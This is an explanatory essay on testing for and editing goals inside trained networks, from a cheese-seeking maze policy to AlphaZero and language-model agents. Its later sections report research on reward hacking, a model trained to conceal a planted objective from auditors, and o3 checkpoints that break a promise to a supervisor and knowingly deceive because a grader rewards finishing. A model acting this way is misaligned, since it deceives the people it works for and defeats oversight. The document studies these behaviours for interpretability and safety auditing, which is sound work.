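*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to edit a goal inside a trained network. It studies a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, and its input is a small colour image of the whole maze. In its 100,000 training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 squares at the top right, and the network received a reward of 10 for reaching it.

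When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. The mazes have no loops, so each has at most one square where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner part. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in mazes with such a decision square and tried to predict which way the mouse would go. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4 per cent of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time:

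- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The distance from the cheese to the corner helped prediction most, since accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent without it and stayed above 81 per cent when either of the others was removed. The effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square is the most revealing, because the mouse has to walk around the walls, and only the number of steps should matter to an agent that wants its reward soon. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of cheese, and that the network has several goals that depend on context. A heuristic such as "go up and right unless there is cheese close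 by" would produce the same statistics, so whether to call this a goal or a heuristic depends on what is inside the network.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels of 16×16 numbers, or 32,768 in all. The researchers looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 with high activations at the cheese's position. They tested these 11 by resampling, a form of activation patching in which they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choice largely, but not entirely, through the cheese's position.

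A broader version of the test gave weaker results. In 30 mazes, the researchers measured the average change in action probabilities across all open squares and compared the 11 channels with 11 random others.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

If the cheese channels carried only the cheese's position, the top left figure would be close to zero. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts. However, an average over all squares may hide large changes at the decision squares, where a change matters most.

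### Moving the target with one number

Mini and colleagues then manually set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the position where they wanted the mouse to go, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to that part of the maze instead of to the cheese. The edit didn't always work, but the mouse doesn't always go to the cheese without an edit either.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and targeted each square of the maze in turn. The score for a square *t* steps from the start is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the *t* actions that lead straight to it:

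score = (π(*a*₀ | *s*₀) × π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × … × π(*a*_*t*−1 | *s*_*t*−1))^(1/*t*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the network gives to action *a* at square *s*. In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These aren't success rates. On a ten-step path, the mouse would walk straight to the target about 1 per cent of the time with a score of 0.647 and under 3 per cent of the time with a score of 0.695, though it might still arrive after a wrong step or two. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target, so the corner still influenced where the mouse went after the edit.

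The network represents the position of the cheese redundantly, in at least 11 channels. It must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find, because putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits.

The edits also don't change why the mouse goes to that position. An activation of +5.5 in channel 55 works much like making the mouse see cheese that isn't there, so the mouse goes somewhere else but is still seeking cheese. Changing its goal would mean, for example, making it avoid cheese while it still registers where the cheese is, or making it seek some other object.

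Another of their experiments supports this reading. They took the network's activations for a maze with cheese, subtracted its activations for the same maze without cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations while the mouse was in the maze made it much less likely to go for the cheese, usually with the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector might be expected to make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese if the vector measured how much the network favours cheese, but it didn't. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese lay within about two squares of the original position. It therefore seems to represent the presence of cheese at a particular place, not how good cheese is.

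The researchers made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version in which the mouse could get further into the top right. Adding it drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. Adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects, which is useful for control. It also suggests that two partly separate tendencies guide the mouse and that no single part of the network stores whichever goal is active.

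Probing networks from the same family for a target's position gave limited evidence about their goals. In a network trained to reach cheese, probes could decode the cheese's position from the middle and later layers better than in an untrained network or one trained to reach the top-right corner. In mazes that also contained a red gem, the cheese network's later layers held information about the cheese and the mouse, but no more about the gem than an untrained network did. An observer who knew that the goal was either the cheese or the gem could therefore guess which. But a network trained to avoid cheese would give the same result, since it would need the cheese's position just as much. Probes could also decode the top-right corner from all three networks, so they couldn't distinguish the one trained to reach it.

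### Goals in activations and goals in weights

A goal that never changes may not appear in the activations at all. Consider a thermostat built as a tiny neural network that keeps a room at 20 degrees. Its input is the room's temperature *T*, and it has two hidden neurons:

*h*₁ = max(0, 20 − *T*) and *h*₂ = max(0, *T* − 20)

The network turns on the heating if *h*₁ is at least as large as *h*₂, and the cooling otherwise. At 18 degrees, *h*₁ is 2 and *h*₂ is 0, so the heating comes on. The target temperature, 20, is a bias, a constant that belongs to the network's weights. It isn't one of the activations, which are *T*, *h*₁ and *h*₂.

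The number 20 need not even appear in the network. Multiplying the weights and biases going into the hidden neurons by 3, and dividing the weights coming out by 3, leaves the thermostat's behavior exactly the same but changes its biases to 60 and −60.

We could make this thermostat keep the room at 23 degrees either by changing both biases or by subtracting 3 from the temperature reading, so that a room at 23 degrees registers as 20. The second edit works by giving the thermostat a false reading, as the cheese edit did to the mouse. If the thermostat had a dial, the target would be an input, so there would be an activation for it that we could read and change.

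A planner can also keep its goal in its weights. Imagine a maze program that predicts where each plan would take the mouse, then scores that position with the function

*V* = −(|*m*_x − *s*_x| + |*m*_y − *s*_y|)

where (*m*_x, *m*_y) is the position of the mouse and (*s*_x, *s*_y) that of a yellow star. The highest possible score is 0, when the mouse is at the star. The program also tracks the position of a red gem, but the function gives it no weight. No variable in the program stands for "I want the star". The preference consists in which coordinates the function uses. To send the mouse to the gem with its planning skill intact, a researcher could swap the weights on the star's coordinates with those on the gem's, or feed the gem's coordinates into the place meant for the star's.

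A researcher could try to discover such a goal by varying the situations given to the evaluation function and seeing which scores highest. This is easy here because the function is known. In a trained network, the researcher would first have to find the function, and there may not be a separate one.

### Later attempts

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, reports an attempt to apply Wentworth's idea to an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent, a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps to gather resources, make tools, fight monsters and complete a long list of achievements, so it would have benefited from a general ability to pursue changing subgoals.

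Probes on the agent's activations could predict its likely goals, but probes on the raw observation alone did just as well. Adding the probes' directions to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals. The post concludes that the agent doesn't represent explicit goals in its activations. The failed steering is stronger evidence for this than the probe results, because the agent could still represent a goal that is obvious from the observation. Both results apply only to goals that a linear probe can read.

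Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further on single tasks, such as killing cows, and then transplanted some of a copy's changed weights into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights out of 5 million were enough to make the original do as well on the new task as the copy. Each task needed its own set of weights, which training on that task had already found. The researcher interprets these weights as goal-specific reflexes that the transplant strengthens. The result resembles retargeting, but the researcher found no set of weights that could be redirected to an arbitrary goal.

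Reversing a weight change doesn't necessarily reverse a goal, either. In an earlier experiment, a small agent trained for a long time on one reward and then briefly on another. After the weight changes from the second round were subtracted and a little retraining restored the agent's abilities, it showed no sign of avoiding the second reward. The second round had changed the agent's skills as well as whatever it was aiming for, so the subtraction didn't isolate a goal.

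*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a University of Cape Town master's thesis, follows up the cheese study with an agent that has several targets. The agent is a small convolutional network trained on a game called Heist, where it has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks in front of a gem. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, it could have gone straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first 93 per cent of the time.

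Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go to the green key first 94 per cent of the time, and it could still navigate the maze. This changed the target more cleanly than any edit in the cheese maze. The network doesn't seem to have a separate channel for each key. Strongly negative activations mark regions that still matter, and they rise towards zero as the agent collects the keys. Adding a constant therefore makes the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. So the edit probably changes the network's record of its progress without changing the fixed order of targets. That wouldn't explain why subtracting 5.8 sent the agent to the red key in 52 per cent of runs, and the thesis doesn't fully explain it either.

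The large offsets also push activations outside their normal range, so they may work through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Setting the activations to zero keeps them within that range. When the researcher did this in three arms of the maze, the agent went to the fourth arm every time. When the keys were shuffled, the agent avoided the edited arms whichever key they held. Like the cheese channels, these activations control where the agent goes more than what it is looking for.

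*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) goes further by training the edits. It keeps a robot-control network fixed and uses reinforcement learning with a new reward to train a second network, which adjusts the first one's activations at each moment. The right adjustment depends on the robot, its surroundings and the other robots, so the second network has to learn how to pursue the new goal. Success with this method would show that the fixed network has reusable skills, but not that it has a goal variable, because the new goal and part of the skill needed to reach it are in the second network.

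### Making AlphaZero lose or draw

Making AlphaZero's full program aim to lose mostly requires changing its search. The search should choose moves that lower AlphaZero's result on both players' turns, because a normal opponent still wants to win. Reversing every sign would instead treat losses as wins for both players, so the search would pick the opponent's moves as if the opponent also wanted to lose.

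The policy head would still propose good moves, but the search can overcome this, as it did in the queen sacrifice. Suppose the policy head gives a sensible move a probability of 98 per cent and a blunder 2 per cent. The value head gives +0.2 after the sensible move and −0.9 after the blunder, so for a player trying to lose, the moves are worth −0.2 and +0.9. (These numbers are invented, and the constant *c* in the search formula is again 2.) The search tries the sensible move in the first 23 simulations and the blunder in the 24th. After 800 simulations, it has tried the blunder about 750 times.

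The value head's output no longer predicts the result in this new contest, because the value head was trained on games in which both sides tried to win. A player at +0.9 who starts giving pieces away will soon lose. The output still ranks positions usefully, since worse positions are closer to a loss. But it would be a poor guide against an opponent who also wanted to lose. AlphaZero would then have to force the opponent to give checkmate, and extra pieces might help with that.

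Playing for a draw is harder. Choosing the position with a value closest to zero doesn't work, because an expected result doesn't show how likely a draw is. Suppose one position leads to 50 wins and 50 losses in a hundred games, and another leads to 30 wins, 60 draws and 10 losses. A program following this rule would choose the first, with a value of 0, over the second, with a value of +0.2, even though the first never leads to a draw. Leela's value head could distinguish the two because it gives a separate probability of a draw, but AlphaZero's gives only the expected result. The search would also have to keep two averages for each move, using the chance of a draw to choose the program's own moves and the expected result to choose its opponent's.

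None of this tests the policy head, which has no search to reprogram. Reversing its ranking would make it play the move it gives the lowest probability, but that move may be harmless. The head is trained to imitate a search that gives nearly all bad moves a probability close to zero, so training does little to make it rank them by how badly they lose. A proper test would need an internal estimate of the result for each candidate move. The researcher would reverse the effect of that estimate on the move probabilities, change nothing else, and compare the edited network with one trained from the start to lose.

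The network edited to lose should lose quickly even where the usual signs are misleading. In the position with the queen sacrifice on g8, it should keep its queen, because sacrificing it wins. A network edited to draw should, when it is ahead, trade into the endgame with a bishop and edge pawn if the bishop can't control the promotion corner, and avoid that endgame if the bishop can. A player trying to win would do the opposite.

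Losing is the easiest new goal to give a chess network, because an accurate estimate of who will win is also an accurate estimate of who will lose. An edit that produced skilful losing would be good evidence that the network uses an estimate of the result. Failing to make it collect pawns would be much weaker evidence that it doesn't, for the reason the Stockfish example gives. AlphaZero's network has only ever had one goal, like the thermostat without a dial, so its preference for winning over losing may lie in the weights that make a higher estimate raise a move's probability, rather than in an activation.

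Researchers could make the goal adjustable by training a new version with an extra input that specifies whether to win, lose or draw each game, and scoring the result against that goal. Agents that receive their goal as an input are already common. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent learns one list of numbers to represent each situation and another to represent the goal, and it moves towards situations whose numbers resemble the goal's. When the experimenters gave one patch of the environment the same representation as the goal, the agent often detoured into it on the way to the real goal. It went around a room that they had given the opposite representation.

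In that agent, the goal has a known location and editing it has a predictable effect, because the designers built the comparison with the goal into the training. A chess network with a dial would be harder to interpret. It might use one estimate of the result in three different ways, or it might learn three sets of heuristics and switch between them according to the dial. Either kind of network would respond correctly to the three settings it was trained on. To tell them apart, a researcher could train the network only to win and to draw, then reverse its estimate of the result and see whether it plays to lose.

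## Applying the tests to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running commands on a computer, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers first train the model to predict text, then usually train it with reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a program or another model) scores its output. These stages have different objectives, and the grader may change from task to task. Training therefore has no single target outcome comparable to winning in AlphaZero's loss, so researchers have to propose an end goal before they can test for one.

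Much of what the agent aims for comes from its prompt. If a user asks it to repair a program, its task goal is a working program. A standing goal is one the model learned in training and pursues whatever the prompt asks for. Suppose a coding agent's standing goal is to get its grader's approval. It will usually repair the program as asked, because graders usually approve of working programs. But if the grader only checks whether the program passes some tests, and the agent can edit those tests, the two goals favour different actions.

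A language-model agent receives its task goal as an input, so if it acts on that goal, its activations must carry some trace of it. A standing goal never changes and may exist only in the weights. AlphaZero's network has only a standing goal, so finding a task goal inside a language model is weak evidence about whether a chess network represents winning.

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they act, which provides a kind of evidence that chess networks don't. But a model may not act on a goal it writes down, or may act on one it never mentions.

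### An agent that has to reach a square

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes tests of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that anyone can download, on a task with a stated goal. The prompt contains a grid map, which marks the agent as A, the goal as G and each piece of wall as #, and an instruction to reach G in as few steps as possible. The agent sees the whole map and chooses one move at a time. The researchers made ten grids for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, ran the agent ten times on each grid, and compared its moves with optimal moves computed by an exact path-finding program.

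On open grids, every move the agent made was among the best available, but in the densest mazes only 67 per cent were. Mirroring, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a habit like the cheese-maze mouse's tendency to head for the top right.

The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the model learned from text about games to associate keys with progress, which would be a weak standing preference that conflicts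 with the task goal. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which contained the same instructions with and without a door, including a line marked as important about picking up the key before opening the door. Repeating the test with a prompt that never mentions doors would help to distinguish these explanations.

To see what the agent represents, the researchers recorded activations just before the model began to reason and again after it finished, just before it gave its move. A probe used these activations and a square's coordinates to predict what was on that square. On 11×11 grids, a linear probe was right for 39 per cent of squares and a small neural network for 76 per cent. The small network nearly always marked the goal's square as the goal, but it also marked several squares around it. Its best single guess was less than two steps from the goal on average, even on 15×15 grids.

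The number of steps left to the goal is the closest equivalent here to AlphaZero's value, since a shorter distance always means a better position. Probes could predict this number only roughly, with an average error of about three steps and an *r*² below 0.5.

After the model had reasoned, its map was harder to decode, but its next move was easier to decode. Accuracy on the squares fell from 75 to 60 per cent. A different probe, which predicted the next ten moves at once, got the first move correct 42 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66 per cent afterwards. For sequences of five moves or more, this probe did better with the activations from before reasoning, but it predicted the first five moves all correctly only 7 per cent of the time. Random guessing would do so about once in a thousand attempts, but it is a weak baseline because an agent that has just moved right will often move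 right again.

The researchers also checked whether the agent's mistakes would have been correct on the map that the probe had decoded. On average, 58 per cent would have been, which suggests that the agent was often pursuing the goal with an imprecise picture of the grid. But of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61 and 87 per cent were right on the real grid, depending on its size. So the agent had better information about the grid than the probe could decode.

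For a causal test, they used activation patching on pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was best in both. Patching a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer did change it, at either the map tokens or the token just before the answer. They conclude that information about the task is spread over many layers. But patching every layer reveals little about goals. Copying all the activations for the map is almost the same as showing the agent the other map, and copying all the activations just before the answer probably copies a decision the model has already made.

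The agent therefore passes the decoding test for the position of G, but the study doesn't show whether it passes the dependence test. The decoding result is also limited because these probes, like the ones for the cheese's position, can't distinguish seeking G from avoiding it. A better test would keep the map the same and change the instruction, for example from reaching G to reaching the key. A representation of the task goal should then switch from G's square to the key's, while the representation of the map stays the same.

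### Signals that predict success

Other researchers have looked for a variable that predicts whether the model will succeed, which would be a closer counterpart to a win probability. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, define the value of a partly written answer as

*V*(*s*_*t*) = E[ *r*(*s*_*T*) | *s*_*t* ]

where *s*_*t* is the question plus the first *t* tokens of the answer, and *r*(*s*_*T*) is 1 if the finished answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They trained small networks to predict this value from a model's activations. A probe that used less than 1 per cent of the activations did about as well as one that used them all, and they call this small group value neurons.

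Before the model writes anything, the value neurons only weakly predict whether it will answer correctly. Xu and colleagues measure this by AUC, the probability that a question the model goes on to answer correctly gets a higher score than one it gets wrong; guessing gives 0.5. The value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 0.62 for the length of the question alone.

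They then set the top 1 per cent of value neurons in one early layer of a 7-billion-weight model to zero:

| Questions | Type | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Recalling facts | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Recalling facts | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Zeroing the same number of random neurons hardly affected the MATH500 score. In another layer, zeroing the value neurons lowered it to 1.2 per cent.

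The model needs these neurons to reason, but that doesn't establish that it uses them as an estimate of success. If it did, losing the estimate should make it worse at choosing between approaches, or at detecting when one has failed. A score close to zero looks more like general damage. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mention that the value neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. The contrast with factual questions is also weaker than it looks, because their answers are short, and damage has more chances to cause an error in a long chain of reasoning.

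A related group of neurons, which Xu and colleagues call dopamine neurons, tracks how much each new paragraph raises or lowers the chance of a right answer. The researchers had three models write four versions of each paragraph and kept the version that a probe on these neurons scored highest. This gave 72 per cent correct answers on MATH500, compared with 66 per cent when they picked a version at random. An outside program used the signal to choose, as AlphaZero's search uses the value head, so the result doesn't show whether the model itself uses the signal.

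*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a stronger prediction. A linear probe predicted whether a model's program would pass its tests before the model had written any of it, with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 when predicting from prompt length. Reasoning can make such signals harder to find, as it did with the map of the grid. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that when GPT-OSS-20B used its highest reasoning setting, a linear probe reached only 0.64 on one measure of success, while a small neural network reached 0.76.

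However, a probe can predict success well just by detecting which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Within either task, its AUC is 0.5, equivalent to guessing, because it gives every attempt the same score. On a collection of 80,000 attempts, the same kind of predictor reached 0.945 overall and 0.5 within tasks.

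Comparing attempts at the same task removes the easiest proxy, task difficulty, just as comparing chess positions with equal material removes material count. Early in an attempt, the methods that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested scored only 0.50 to 0.55 on this comparison, and probes on activations were also weak. In one collection, the score rose to 0.65 after 20 turns. The probe for correct programs used one attempt per task, so its score of 0.88 may largely reflect task difficulty.

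An agent also can't choose its next action from an estimate of difficulty alone, just as a chess network can't choose a move from the value of the current position alone. In all these studies, success meant passing a check, and right answers were normally the ones that were rewarded. A signal that seems to represent whether an answer is right could equally represent whether it will be rewarded.

### An audit of a planted goal

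*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an experiment in which the researchers knew the model's standing goal because they had given it that goal themselves. They made up a list of 52 errors that might be made by a reward model, which is a grader trained to imitate human ratings. One error was to give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette.

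Anthropic first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Anthropic tested the model on the other five, and on new errors introduced only during testing, to find out whether it had learned 47 separate habits or something more general. The model exploited those too. The behaviours have nothing in common except their supposed effect on the score, so Anthropic concludes that the model had learned to aim for high scores from reward models. At this stage the model readily admitted its aim, so Anthropic also trained it to conceal the reason for its behaviour.

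Four teams who knew nothing of this then investigated the model, three of them with access to a sample of its training data. After some time, each team was told about one of the odd behaviours and had to explain its cause and list others with the same cause. Only the three teams with the data succeeded. Finding the small part of the training data that described the errors of reward models helped them most.

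The teams tried many methods. One was to begin the model's answer with a fake private note about what not to mention, which the model sometimes continued by mentioning reward models. Some teams used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. The fastest team was a single researcher, who succeeded in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the active features, and found one that responded to the documents about reward models.

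Anthropic later found the documents just as easily without using the model's activations, by searching the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence. This weakened the earlier impression that the activation-based method could read knowledge the model was concealing.

The features were more useful than the search in a harder case. Searching the data for texts like a chocolate omelette recipe found only more recipes. But while the model was writing the recipe, features for reward-model errors were active alongside those for cooking, and turning the error features on and off affected whether the model added chocolate. This dependence test was the interpretability tools' strongest contribution to the audit.

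These features, though, represent knowledge about reward models. The model's goal would be whatever makes it act on that knowledge, and changing that goal should affect all 52 behaviours at once, including those Anthropic never trained. A stronger test would edit the model so that it sought low scores, or tried to please someone else, while still recognising each error.

### Why methods need a known answer

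Because Anthropic knew the right answer, it could discover that a plain text search worked as well as the features. If nobody knows a model's goal, a method that always attributes the model's behavior to the grader would look as successful as one that works.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI set out to measure how far a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore trained models on thousands of invented documents to change what the models believed the grader rewarded. The method resembles reward devaluation experiments in rats.

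To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. An early form of the method, which used documents about one party at a time, failed because each model's behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. The models' written reasoning showed that they inferred what one party wanted from documents about another. For example, after training on documents about a law that required a certain style of code, the model that aimed to please the leadership reasoned that the leadership must want to follow the law. Without these three models, the researchers might have taken the same result in an ordinary model as evidence of reward-seeking.

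The final method sets two parties against each other. For one copy of a model, the documents describe a grader that prefers a harmless style *f* and users who prefer the opposite. For another copy, the preferences are the other way round. If *R* is the share of the copy's programs that use *f*, the measure is

Δ = logit *R*(grader prefers *f*) − logit *R*(users prefer *f*)

where logit *R* is the log odds of *R*. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. This method identified the right party for most combinations of model and task. The exception was the model that should have pleased users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues explain that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and that the training to please users had worked less well. That is plausible, and the model did move towards users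 compared with the original. But a method with a slight bias towards graders would produce the same exception.

Even a method that passes such checks may fail on a goal that arose unplanned. Anthropic planted its goal through documents that explicitly name it, which gave the auditors something to search for and probably gave the model a clear concept of the goal. The auditors also knew that something was wrong. A goal that grew out of reinforcement learning may have no documents describing it and no name in the model's vocabulary, and it could be a mixture of several tendencies. Anthropic warns that in a real case, a small part of the data may not be enough to explain the problem.

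Researchers could make the check harder by using chess, where they can set the goal through the loss instead of describing it in text. They could train one network to win and another to finish with the most material, keep everything else the same, and see whether a method can tell them apart. The probes in the maze study that could read the top-right corner from every network, whatever its training goal, would fail this check.

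### Reasoning about the grader

Højmark and colleagues then applied their method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents described conflicts among users, the leadership and the law, the results changed much less over training.

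They also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can finish the job only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

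On the logit scale, the gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. This is good evidence that the late copy's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader, and that training strengthened this dependence. It doesn't show that approval is the model's end goal. Højmark and colleagues explain that a model might seek approval as an end in itself or as a means to another goal, such as avoiding further changes to its weights, and that their measure can't distinguish the two. A habit of doing whatever graders are known to like might also produce this behaviour, just as a chess network can favour material without predicting the result.

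In principle, the written reasoning could help decide between these explanations, and sometimes it is very direct. In one example, a late copy of o3 worked out that it would have to break its promise, described this as deception, and went ahead because it expected to be graded on finishing the task. But Højmark and colleagues chose that example for its clarity, and across their tests the reasoning often did not match the action. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 models wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of runs but acted on what the grader wanted in 39 to 42 per cent, so in some runs they did what the grader wanted without writing about graders. In another case, a model chose what users wanted but wrote that it did so because graders would reward it, so its action alone would have looked obedient.

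Training can also change what a model writes about its goal without removing the goal, as Anthropic deliberately did in the audit. A stated goal is therefore worth testing, and one test is easy because the goal is written as text. A researcher can replace the stated goal with a different one, let the model continue from there, and see whether its action changes. If the action stays the same, the original statement did not lead to it.

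A model's activations can reveal reasoning about graders that its text leaves out. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning and found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, linear probes could distinguish tasks that were easier to cheat on from those that were harder to cheat on, and the distinction grew during training. When Anthropic steered the model away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

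The steering result comes closer than any other to a dependence test for a standing goal in a large commercial model. But the direction that Anthropic changed represents the grader, and a model could use information about its grader to work out what the task requires without having approval as a goal. Steering could also lower reward by damaging the model's abilities. To rule that out, a researcher would need tasks where pleasing the grader and doing what the user asked require different actions, and would have to show that steering makes the model competently do what the user asked.

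A different approach uses gradients, the changes to the weights that a piece of reasoning would cause if the model trained on it. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports that gradients detected cheating on mathematics, code and logic tasks over 25 per cent better, in relative terms, than strong alternatives, including a monitor that reads the written reasoning. This helps to catch cheating, but a model can cheat through a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without having a general goal of earning reward.

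### Whether internal evidence would persuade anyone

Suppose researchers found a standing goal inside a model that had never visibly misbehaved. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that this would probably not lead a company to take costly action such as withdrawing the model. Even if the method had strong support in theory and experiment, people without the technical background would have to trust a claim such as "the deception probe fires" without being able to check it. The essay concludes that the evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

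The same essay gives several reasons why internal evidence would still be useful. Researchers could use it to find an input that makes the model do something plainly wrong, and then show people the behaviour. If a model has already sabotaged a piece of research, its activations could help show whether it did so deliberately. Staff who do trust the method could take more precautions, and developers could use a reliable detector to test ways of preventing the problem. The essay also cautions that someone who searches hard enough can probably find an input that makes any model look dangerous.

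One reader of the essay thought interpretability researchers should take it as a challenge to explain their findings better. Another worried that developers who train a model against a detector may only teach it to hide from that detector. This concern applies especially to goals, because the model in Anthropic's audit had already learned to conceal its aim from anyone who asked.

The objection is about what convinces people, so it doesn't make a finding about a network's internals any less likely to be true. It also matters less for the dependence, context and editing tests, which all end in something the model does, than for decoding, which produces only a number. In Anthropic's audit, someone who has never heard of a sparse autoencoder can still see that the omelette contains chocolate only when the features are on.
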